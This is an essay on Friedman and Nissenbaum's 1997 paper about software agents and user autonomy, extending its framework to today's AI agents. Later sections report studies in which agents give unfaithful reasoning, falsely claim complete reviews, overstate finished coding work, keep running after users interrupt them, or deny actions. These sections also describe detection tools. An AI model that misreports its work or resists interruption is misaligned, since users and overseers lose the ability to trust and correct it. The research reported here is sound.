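# Friedman and Nissenbaum's "Software Agents and User Autonomy" (1997)

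## The 1997 paper and what it means by user autonomy

*Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997) is a four-page paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum on how to judge software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf with some independence. Friedman was then a computer scientist at Colby College, and Nissenbaum worked at Princeton's University Center for Human Values. The existing literature judged agents mainly by how well they performed. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed also judging them by whether they support the user's autonomy, which is roughly the user's capability to act on their own decisions and for their own reasons.

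"Software Agents and User Autonomy" appeared in the proceedings of the First International Conference on Autonomous Agents, held in Marina del Rey, California, in February 1997. According to the organisers' account in Johnson and Hayes-Roth's *The First Autonomous Agents Conference* (1998), the conference accepted 59 of 168 submissions, on expert assistants, robots, animated characters and software agents, and drew around 50 reporters and other press representatives. The organisers held the meeting partly because the Web had grown so much that people could no longer find things on it unaided. They wanted working systems and left abstract theory to other conferences, so a paper on the value of autonomy was slightly unusual there.

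Pattie Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software* (1995) that commercial software agents barely deserved the name. A typical mail agent followed rules that its owner had typed in, such as forwarding every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory was building programs that learned such rules by recording what the user did, and then offered to take over. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), a printed debate with Shneiderman, Maes also listed Letizia, which scanned ahead of a person's Web browsing for pages likely to interest them; Firefly, which recommended films; and Kasbah, a marketplace where programs bought and sold second-hand books and CDs for their owners.

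According to the abstract of the 1997 paper, the literature already had six criteria for a good agent: competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. A mail filter that met them would, roughly, be able to sort mail, catch everything it should, put each message in the right place, work quickly, work consistently, and have an owner willing to rely on it. Friedman and Nissenbaum call user autonomy an "essential complement" to these criteria, and the abstract does not suggest that autonomy should outrank them.

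A result from the same conference shows why the addition matters. Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe a talk on Guardian, a program for monitoring patients after heart surgery. On a patient simulator, eight of ten intensive-care physicians and nurses made serious errors, some of them life-threatening, while Guardian diagnosed and treated the patient correctly in all 100 trials. These results are impressive for correctness and reliability, but they do not show whether a physician working with Guardian could find out why it recommended a treatment or steer it towards a different aim.

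"Software Agents and User Autonomy" defines user autonomy and gives a rationale for it. It offers a framework for how an agent's design can promote or undermine that autonomy, for example through what the agent lets the user do and what the user can find out about the agent. It also considers when limits on users are justifiable.

### The definition, part by part

Most of the wording of the 1997 paper's definition appeared a year earlier in Friedman and Nissenbaum's *User Autonomy* (1996), a proposal for a workshop at CHI 96, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The proposal defines autonomy as the capability to act on "one's own decisions" and take direction from "one's own reasons, desires, and goals". Friedman's report on the workshop, also titled *User Autonomy* (1998), repeats this definition, credits the 1997 paper among its sources, and adds that an autonomous person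 sets goals and determines the means of reaching them.

The first important word is "capability", because it makes autonomy depend on what users are able to do, which can differ from how they feel. A user who happily adjusts a slider that has no effect on their mail filter has lost a good deal of autonomy. A user who could rewrite the filter's rules has lost none, even if they never do so. Later research often blurs this distinction. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 and found that "autonomy" sometimes meant a feeling of being in control and sometimes a person's material influence over a situation, and that few of the papers defined it.

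The 1996 proposal illustrates the next phrase, "one's own decisions", with a colleague, Jim, who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office. After the first session, Jim noticed that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He taped an index card over the lens as a flap and sewed a felt bag for the microphone. The equipment worked very well for the calls, but it took away Jim's decision about when he was on view, which he regained only by making these covers.

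The phrase "one's own reasons, desires, and goals" adds a further requirement, because a person can decide freely and still serve someone else's purpose. For example, a shopping program might let its user choose freely among three products that were all picked because their makers paid for placement. According to the 1998 report, users may discover their goals by using a technology, and the people around them may influence what they want. This is sensible, since hardly anyone would count as autonomous otherwise, but the definition includes no test for when influence has gone so far that a goal is no longer the user's own.

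Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of agents, raised a related concern in the same period. In *My Problem with Agents*, he describes a fear that people will gradually simplify their tastes and habits to fit the categories in an agent's database, so that the agent looks clever because its user has become easier to represent. Such a person still gets what they ask for and, in a sense, acts on their own desires. Burr and colleagues (2018) have since analysed software agents that stand between people and their news, entertainment and shopping as an important influence on behaviour. Their analysis makes Lanier's fear look less far-fetched than it may have when the agents in question recommended music.

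The last part of the definition, determining the means, is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent, because people use agents to avoid working out the means themselves. A strict reading would make every act of delegation a loss of autonomy. Friedman and Nissenbaum cannot have intended that, because their framework allows for agents that promote autonomy. The more workable reading is that users determine the means when they choose what to delegate and on what terms, and can take it back.

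The 1998 report gives a short argument for protecting autonomy. Autonomy is fundamental to human flourishing and self-development, and technology can promote human values, so designers should ask how to build technology that enhances autonomy. The report cites two moral philosophers for the first premise. Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard freedom and well-being as goods, because no one can act successfully without them. Thomas Hill's *Autonomy and Self-Respect* (1991) collects Kantian essays on what people owe to themselves and one another as self-governing persons.

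The paper relies on these philosophers without repeating their arguments, so a reader who doubts the premise has to read the originals. Still, it gives a reason for valuing autonomy, which much of the field does not. Of the papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, 57 left the value of autonomy or agency implicit or unclear. Grounding autonomy in flourishing also explains why it needs its own place beside the six performance criteria. If self-direction is part of a good life, excellent results from an agent do not fully make up for a lack of it.

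### User autonomy and agent autonomy

The word "autonomous" in the 1997 conference's name refers to agent autonomy, the extent to which a program acts without its user's involvement. Agent autonomy can increase while user autonomy increases, decreases or stays the same.

Kasbah illustrates how giving an agent more autonomy can either increase or reduce the user's. In Maes's example, a user tells an agent to sell a CD, asking $12 at first, accepting no less than $9, taking up to two months, and holding out on price until near the end. The agent then negotiates alone, so it has more autonomy than a program that checks with its owner before each offer. The user also has more autonomy, because the sale follows the user's terms and leaves the user free to do other things. If the designers let the agent lower the $9 limit whenever it calculated that a quick sale would be better, the agent would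 gain further autonomy but the user would lose some, because the program would replace the user's judgement of what the CD is worth with its own estimate.

User autonomy is easily confused with the autonomy of the software itself. In *Towards a set of Measures for Evaluating Software Agent Autonomy*, Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues call for "comprehensive measures of excellence" for agents, a phrase that also appears in the 1997 abstract, but they set out to measure the software's autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request, so a chatbot becomes a user when it consults a specialised medical agent. Friedman and Nissenbaum's concern applies only to the person who asked the medical question, who may now be two steps away from the program doing the work.

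Some writers treat the conflict as normal for the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that systems able to write and run their own code beyond set constraints could override human control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. This argument is mainly about safety, and it concerns many people besides the user. But it shares the main point of the CD example, that what matters is which decisions the person keeps.

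### The debate between Maes and Shneiderman

In the same months, there was a livelier debate about whether people should use agents at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users act on visible objects, see the result at once, and can easily reverse every step. He debated Maes in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent interfaces and again in March at CHI 97, before and after the Autonomous Agents conference.

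Maes's best argument was about scale. Direct manipulation dates from a time when a computer held a limited number of files, each where its owner had put it. The Web had no such order and changed constantly, most of its new users had no training, and they had more and more things to keep track of. People have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point, and a better interface would not change that. Maes would not repair a car engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so, and was content to give up control over the details as long as the mechanic did the work reasonably well.

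Shneiderman's case was based on responsibility. People can answer for what a system does only if they can predict and control it. They also stop using systems they cannot predict. Shneiderman said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation when they are unsure what it will do, and so lose its help in an emergency. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), the written statements by Maes, Shneiderman and Miller for the second debate, also includes Shneiderman's doubts that a program could work out what users intend or act well on vague goals. Shneiderman's positive argument used a visual display of 4,700 juvenile court cases, in which an unexpected pattern of lines turned out to be a batch of drug arrests from a single day. People could see the pattern in a moment, though no programmer would have told an agent to look for it.

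Neither refuted the other's best point. Maes observed that the court records were tidy data used by professionals, and Shneiderman had no comparable display for the whole Web. Maes discussed only tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a dull Web page, and so did not answer the cockpit example. By the end they had moved closer. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman allowed that adaptive methods could be useful out of sight, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable.

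Shneiderman and Maes debated which style of interface serves people better, while Friedman and Nissenbaum's question applies to either style. Jim's camera, which was not an agent and made no guesses about him, still failed to support his autonomy, whereas a Kasbah agent that keeps to its owner's price limit supports autonomy rather well. Shneiderman and Maes also talked a good deal about whether users feel in control, and Shneiderman's main demand was for studies of user performance on realistic tasks. Friedman and Nissenbaum define autonomy in terms of capability, so they ask whether users actually have control and whose goals it serves.

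Maes had raised a similar question in 1995, asking whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or teach better ones, and who decides what is better. Shneiderman, on the other side of the debate over agents, raised a related concern when he complained that the organisers of the Autonomous Agents conference had refused to list the supervision of agents among its topics. The conference did include Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper.

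### Its place in the authors' work

The paper is one of several joint works by Friedman and Nissenbaum. The Value Sensitive Design Lab's *Publications* list shows a workshop on minimising bias in computer systems in 1995 and the article "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996. That article ends by proposing that freedom from bias be one of the criteria for judging a system, along with reliability, accuracy and efficiency, and the 1997 paper's proposal takes the same form. The CHI 96 workshop on user autonomy met in April 1996, while the article was still in press. The 1997 paper then presented the workshop's definition to people building agents.

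Value sensitive design came out of this period. Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe it in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design process. It combines conceptual work on what a value means and whom a design affects, empirical study of the people concerned, and technical study of how a system's properties help or hinder the value. The 1997 paper is mostly conceptual work in this sense. It describes what a designer should look for but does not establish how often real agents fall short.

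Accounts of the approach's origin differ a little, and the 1996 workshop looks like one of several beginnings. Bennett and colleagues write that the workshop led to the approach. In *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), Friedman and Hendry trace its roots further back, to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computing, and date the name to an article Friedman published in 1996. Friedman also edited *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology* (1997), for which CSLI Publications lists "Bias in Computer Systems" as the first chapter. The Value Sensitive Design Lab opened at the University of Washington in 1999.

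Autonomy has remained a theme in this tradition, most recently in *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), a white paper from Delft Design for Values at Delft University of Technology. Friedman returned to agents in 2013 with an invited talk at the successor to the 1997 conference. In the abstract, *Agents of Value*, Friedman says that to act for people effectively and ethically, an agent must itself in some way understand what those people consider important in life, a requirement the earlier definition did not mention.

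## What an agent lets its user do, and how hard it is to direct

Friedman's 1998 workshop report, which adapts the framework of the 1997 paper, names four aspects of a computer system that affect its user's autonomy. Two of them, capability and complexity, concern control. A system may lack something the user needs, or offer it in a form too complicated for them to use. The other two, hidden workings and false information, concern what the user knows about the system.

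### Missing capabilities

A missing capability blocks the user's goal outright. Friedman's example, which resembles Jim's camera, is a multimedia workstation that a leading American computer company designed without a simple hardware switch for the microphone, so people in a video conference had no easy way to get a moment of privacy. Tang's chapter on the case, in the book Friedman edited in 1997, is titled "Eliminating a hardware switch: Weighing economics and values in a design decision". The title suggests that the company left out the switch deliberately, at least partly because of its cost.

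The requirement that a system let users realise their goals is too broad if taken literally. A mail filter that cannot book flights does not reduce its owner's autonomy. The microphone is different because the workstation created the risk of being overheard and gave users no way to deal with it. It is reasonable to count a missing capability against a system only when the user needs that capability to control what the system does. An agent's user needs at least to be able to stop it, change its instructions and reverse its actions.

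Some agents still lack these capabilities. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how people's dealings with agents go wrong, includes cases where users cannot easily pause or redirect an agent, where the agent carries on after they try to interrupt it, and where they cannot undo a mistake. These gaps matter more when an agent takes many steps without input, since an action may take effect before the user can object.

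Norman's *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997) had already called for most of these controls. Norman thought people would accept agents only if they could trace and undo what an agent had done, and if expensive actions required their explicit permission. Both conditions are necessary because some actions, such as sending an email, are practically impossible to reverse, so the user can control them only beforehand.

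### Complexity

A program may be able to do what a user wants but be too complex for the user to direct. Friedman's examples are systems that require convoluted actions for simple results, long sequences of key presses from memory, or intricate calculations before the user can enter anything. These demands become a problem when they exceed the user's skill, memory, attention or physical ability, so the same program can support one person's autonomy and undermine another's. For example, a mail filter that accepts rules only in a programming language gives programmers plenty of control but most other people hardly any.

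Friedman and Nissenbaum accept that some training is necessary, and that a computer-aided design package may require more than an email program. In their view, software compromises autonomy when it requires more training than the user considers reasonable. Under this test, designers cannot blame every difficulty on people who have not read the manual. But the test depends on the user's opinion, which fits awkwardly with a definition based on capability. Someone used to bad software may accept a week's training for a task that a better design would make obvious, while an impatient person may resent ten minutes.

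Training can also serve the developer's goal instead of the user's. One case from the workshop was online tutorials that take people through a product's features to make them proficient, when they only want to solve a problem quickly. The suggested alternative was help that responds to what the user is doing and answers "How do I?" questions.

In 1997 Norman considered agents that learn by watching, agents that copy a demonstration, and simple programming languages for agents, and found none of them satisfactory for complex tasks such as scheduling and making payments. Today's agents seem to avoid much of this difficulty because language models let people instruct them mostly in ordinary language rather than special notation, but users still have to work out what they want and say so.

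Users can find it hard to state all their preferences in advance. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants said they often left out preferences, such as the brand when asking an agent to buy toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against them. This fits Friedman's remark that people may discover their goals by using a technology. An agent that takes instructions only at the start would fail these users, even if they wrote their instructions well. The 1998 list does not include changing goals as a separate aspect, but they make it much more important that users can redirect an agent partway through a task.

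### Why control and simplicity conflict

Friedman points out that giving users more control over a system usually makes it more complex. Users have to learn and remember each new setting, so a designer who adds controls to protect their autonomy may undermine it.

The participants in the 1996 workshop discussed several ways to reduce this conflict. Their main rule of thumb was to start users with a small but powerful set of capabilities and keep further layers available but out of sight. Some programs of the time asked users whether they were novices or experts, and others kept advanced options in a separate preferences menu. A similar method is to start with a simple program and add components only when the user's tasks require them, so users meet the complexity gradually.

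Another suggestion was to let users tailor and extend a system themselves, since designers never know their users perfectly. Users should also be able to explore the system through quick, small and reversible steps, which is close to Shneiderman's direct manipulation. Designers should involve users early, because developers have already made the major decisions by the time most people see a system.

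These suggestions are sensible, but designers decide which controls to hide, and a control that users never find doesn't help them. A microphone switch three menus deep in the workstation would hardly have helped most people. Frequency of use is a poor guide to what belongs in the first layer, because people seldom need to stop an agent in a hurry but have no time to look for the button when they do.

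Another workshop case concerned SOFTIMAGE, which made 3D animation software for professionals. The company imposed few constraints on how they used it, which made the software faster and more flexible but also easier to crash. Some users would tolerate crashes to have more control, while others would give up some control for a more reliable program. Friedman asks which balance is best for autonomy and leaves the question open. Reliability is one of the six older performance criteria, but it also affects autonomy, because a crash stops animators from doing what they set out to do. Letting each user choose the safeguards would help, but it would add another setting.

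Coding agents pose a similar problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users get tired of this and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, but then they have to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They can also turn off all prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

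### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang classify agents by the role left to the user. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- An **operator** plans the research and calls on the agent for particular jobs, such as summarising a report. The agent does nothing without a request or approval.
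- A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit anything it produces or take over at any point.
- A **consultant** comments on the agent's plan and drafts. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit the work directly.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The approver may be able to specify in advance which actions need approval.
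- An **observer** can read a log of the agent's activity and use an emergency off switch.

The user's control declines unevenly along this list. A consultant can no longer step in and do the work, and an observer can stop the work but not redirect it. Even an observer has more control than Jim, whose camera had no off switch.

Roles with fewer controls are not always simpler. An operator has to plan, but an approver has to judge requests about work they have not followed, and an observer has to notice from a log that something is going wrong. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that approvers will lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes.

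Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of how capable it is. User autonomy also depends on whether the user has a say in that choice. A user who can switch from approver to collaborator when a task becomes important has more control than one whom the developer has fixed in either role.

### A purchasing agent under three settings

Suppose a user gives an agent a list of ten household items to buy. For each item, the agent selects a product and pays for it, which makes twenty steps. The user could approve every step, approve only purchases above $25, or just observe. Suppose two of the items cost more than $25, and one approval for each covers both the choice of product and the payment.

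| Setting | Decisions before the start | Approvals during the task | Total decisions | Steps without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 1 (the list) | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| Approve above $25 | 2 (the list and the limit) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Observe only | 1 (the list) | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Making 21 decisions does not give the user much more autonomy than making four. A user who approves every step has done much of the shopping themselves, and by the sixth item may well be approving without reading. The spending limit works more like the lowest acceptable price in Kasbah, because the user sets the terms and leaves the rest to the agent.

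However, a spending limit protects only against expensive mistakes. The agent could spend up to $200 on the other eight items without approval. It could also buy a $4 packet of biscuits containing nuts for a household where someone is allergic to them, unless the user had thought to add a rule about ingredients. The toothpaste would fall below the limit too, so the user might discover that they prefer a certain brand only when the wrong one arrived.

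The observer makes one decision and can still stop the agent, but to do so in time they would have to watch all twenty steps, since stopping the agent after it has paid does not bring the money back. Watching every step takes about as much attention as approving each one and gives less control. For most people the spending limit is probably the best of the three, if they can change it and add conditions while the agent is working.

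### How often people approve, interrupt and correct agents

The best evidence on how people use these controls comes from coding agents. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's data. It is hard to tell from this figure alone whether users approve nearly everything because the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, or because they have stopped reading the requests.

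An experiment can tell these explanations apart by including actions that users ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 actions by an assistant, of which 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went too far. The 121 people who completed it then reviewed the actions the assistant had carried out and marked any they had not wanted. They also rated how much they felt in control. The design therefore measures the feeling of control separately from its results, which a definition of autonomy based on capability requires.

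Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how behaviour changed with experience among Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reported. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

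These figures suggest that as people gain experience, they change how they control the agent, letting it proceed and stepping in when something looks wrong. By Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, this need not reduce users' autonomy, because they chose the arrangement and can still intervene.

There are two reasons for caution. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was an unusually heavy user, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Users who have turned off the approval prompts also have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step that they could otherwise have refused, so part of the increase may be interruptions replacing refusals.

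A user may interrupt an agent just to repeat a request. In one case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked an agent to update a README file, the text that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

When work goes wrong, people mostly redirect agents and rarely take over from them. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task they had done with agents. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, people intervened to move 76% forward, and agents recovered by themselves in 23%. People usually supplied context or clarified the requirements (35.2%), or they diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% of cases and took it over in only 0.7%. Participants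 answered from memory and may have forgotten small corrections. The ability to take over can still be important even if people rarely use it.

The ability to take control of an agent is also not enough if using it requires constant attention. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) includes a preliminary study of eight people. Some of the agents they used let them take control of the screen at any time, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to check. They had to watch continuously to catch an error as it happened, and one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step. The paper proposes that the agent pause and ask for confirmation at suitable points. Participants were content with fewer pauses when the agent was accurate.

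## What the user knows about the agent

People can hardly decide when to check an agent unless they know something about how it works and what it has done. Hidden workings and false information, the other two aspects in Friedman's 1998 report, both undermine this knowledge. Users often know when they lack information and can look for it, but they usually have no reason to look when the information they have is false.

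### Hidden workings

The 1998 report's main example of hidden workings is a mail or news filter that learns from its user. The filter may perform very well, but the user cannot find out why it deleted a message or overlooked a news story. Users see the results but not the rules and data behind them, so they cannot easily tell whether the filter follows their own principles. Friedman asks for this information only where people need it to use a system as they wish, and they don't need to know, for example, how a mail program compresses attachments.

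Some researchers had already built agents that could explain their actions. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe a mail agent that stores each message its user handles and what the user did with it. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar earlier ones by comparing features such as the sender and the keywords in the subject line. It predicts an action from these cases and calculates its confidence in the prediction. The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. The agent makes a suggestion when its confidence is above the lower threshold, and acts without asking when it is above the higher one. It explains its choice by pointing to similar situations in which the user took the same action.

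Friedman and Nissenbaum see some value in such explanations but find them insufficient, because the rules behind the recommendation remain hidden. Suppose the agent deletes a client's message and explains this by citing a newsletter the user deleted last week. The user learns that the agent treated the two messages as similar, but not which other client messages it would delete.

This objection is slightly unfair to Maes and Kozierok, whose agent had no general rules to reveal. They kept individual examples because turning them into rules would lose information, and because users already understood the examples. But the agent did calculate a weight for each feature, and displaying these weights would have let users see whether it was deleting messages mainly because of the sender or because of a word in the subject line.

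Hidden workings can also make a capability useless. On the Macintosh, many software packages came with an installer that put new files where they were needed and sometimes moved or deleted existing ones. This was convenient for people who didn't care about the details. Users could delete files themselves, but when an installation caused problems, they didn't know which files had gone where, so they had trouble finding the fault and could rarely undo the installation completely. A list of the changes would have solved most of this, and anyone who wasn't interested could have ignored it.

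### An illustration: 99.5% accuracy and a broken rule

Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages and makes five errors, all of them deletions of mail from one client. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but it has broken its user's most important rule, "never delete client mail", five times. If the client sent only five messages, the user has received none of them.

A filter that mistakenly left 20 newsletters in the inbox would be only 98% accurate, but this user would be much better off with it. Correctness, one of the six older criteria that Friedman and Nissenbaum list, does not distinguish these cases if every error counts equally.

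Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. If the user examines 20 of the 1,000 messages at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five deletions is about 10%. Explaining a deletion by showing similar cases does not help much either, because the user has to ask about a particular deletion and does not know that it happened. If the filter displayed a rule such as "delete messages from outside the company that mention payment", the user could see the danger before losing any mail.

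### False information

"Software Agents and User Autonomy" gives the example of misrepresentation on a software package. If the package describes the product inaccurately, buyers expect the software to help them reach goals it can't help with. This reduces their autonomy whether or not the company meant to deceive them. For example, if the box falsely promised that a filter never deletes mail from people in the user's address book, even a careful user might stop checking the deleted messages, which they would otherwise probably have done now and then.

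An agent can mislead people even when its packaging is accurate. Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, imagine Stockbroker Stanley, an animated character in a suite of financial software. Stanley has an honest face, a fine suit and well-timed conversation, and advises users on which shares to buy. The advice is abysmal, and thousands of people who took it too seriously lose a great deal of money and sue. Stanley's appearance and manner create a false expectation by suggesting expertise the program lacks.

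### Showing state, history and assumptions

The 1998 report recommends that designers show users relevant information that the system already contains, such as an icon for the machine's current state or a history of an agent's interactions. It also recommends that designers reveal their assumptions about users and how people will use the system.

Maes and Kozierok's agent already had a cartoon face in the corner of the screen that showed whether it was watching, computing a suggestion, unsure or carrying out a task. Users could also ask for a report of everything it had done without approval. The report would help the user who lost the client's mail much more than the face would, because five deletions from the same sender would stand out in a sorted list.

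The designers' assumptions also affected what the agent could learn and retain. They chose by hand which features of a message the agent would compare. If they included none that identified clients, the agent could learn about individual senders but not about clients in general. The agent also discarded its oldest examples when its memory was full, so it might lose what it had learned about a client who wrote once a year. Users who knew this could give the agent a made-up message from that client and show it what to do, a form of training it already supported.

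### Informed consent and browser cookies

Friedman later developed the demand for information into a model of informed consent through work on cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a browser, often to recognise it on later visits. Friedman and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission report from 2000. According to the report, 59% of websites that collected identifying information did so without telling users or asking for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

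The model draws on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects and has five components:

- **Disclosure** means giving accurate information about the benefits and harms that a person might reasonably expect.
- **Comprehension** means that the person interprets this information accurately.
- **Voluntariness** means that nobody controls or coerces the action.
- **Competence** means that the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities needed to consent.
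- **Agreement** means a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw at any time.

This requires more than the 1998 remedies. A complete log of an agent's actions is at best a form of disclosure, and it is of little help to a user who cannot understand it or has no way to refuse.

In *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), Millett, Friedman and Felten used the model to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer changed over five years, starting in 1995. The browsers had improved, but six problems remained. The browsers gave users some information about cookies, but not what harm or benefit to expect from a particular one. Both still accepted every cookie by default, without informing the user. Internet Explorer users who did not want third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

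The researchers then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red and others in green. Clicking an entry showed information about that cookie and controls for managing it. Users could therefore notice cookies without stopping what they were doing.

Trials during this work led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who are constantly asked about trivial matters may start answering by rote, even when a question is important. Claude Code's users have run into the same problem with approval prompts.

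### The reasons AI models give

The sidebar worked because a browser can reliably identify which site set a cookie. An AI agent has no equally reliable source of information about its own reasons. Its behaviour comes from training, which doesn't produce a list of rules that a designer could display. To learn why an agent acted, users depend largely on what the model writes about itself, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

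Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. The experiment gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and inserted hints, some of which appealed to the user's opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Across 41,832 runs, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate of any hint type, at 35.5%.

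A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, which are what most people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases from the same data in which a model had followed a misleading hint. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across individual models. Users can therefore learn much more from some models than from others, but they are unlikely to know which kind they are using.

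The exact rates depend on how researchers classify the texts. Young found that three methods gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so small differences between models mean little. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also quite unlike most work people delegate. Still, a shopping agent could fail in the same way if a sponsored listing influenced its choice but the agent mentioned only the price.

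*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models but far from perfect. The examples that Maes and Kozierok's mail agent cited had determined its suggestion, whereas a language model can give a fluent explanation that leaves out the decisive influence. Friedman's objection to explanations that leave the rules hidden therefore applies even more strongly to these models.

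### The accuracy of agents' reports

Researchers can check an agent's account of its actions more directly by comparing it with a record of those actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

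Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups, which closely match Friedman's distinction between hidden and false information.

| Model | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
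| All 12 models | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Grok-4.6 mostly left the user uninformed, while Claude Opus 5 either disclosed that it hadn't read everything or falsely claimed that it had. A single honesty score would hide this difference, which matters because a user who gets a vague report can ask what the agent read, but is less likely to ask after being told it read everything.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most, 76.8%, and would rank last if judged only by defects found, but their users knew to look further.

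Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents improved coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, were still misleading. These rates probably do not apply to easier tasks. The researchers designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading because simpler collections did not reliably produce the problem.

False reports are also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat's real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the work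 to the wrong repository. The passing tests made the false report more believable. Dealing with a disputed report took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

Users also complain about this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of user-reported failures, includes 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent gave a false account of its actions. In another 204, an agent misdescribed its tools or capabilities, which is the closest modern equivalent of inaccurate claims on software packaging. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done.

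The 1997 framework, as the 1998 report adapts it, treats misrepresentation as a problem with product descriptions. A company writes package copy once, so a single reviewer can correct it for every buyer. But an agent produces a new account of itself with each task, and often only its user can check it.

Showing the agent's history, as Friedman proposed, is still useful because the record of commands and files does not depend on the agent's summary. But few people will read a record of hundreds of steps, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses a language model to compare each of the agent's claims with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when the researchers only asked it to find them. About 91% of FaithDetector's alarms were correct. Such a program can show whether an agent opened a file or ran a test, but there is no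 comparable record of why a shopping agent chose one product over another.

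## When limits on users are justified, and what the analysis leaves out

Friedman and Nissenbaum thought that designers are sometimes justified in limiting users' autonomy. Friedman's 1998 report describes several such limits. Designers may restrict users for safety, whether those users are malicious or mean well but judge badly. They may constrain a user's immediate desires for the sake of a goal the user cares about more. They may also standardise an interface, even if this leaves less room for individual preferences.

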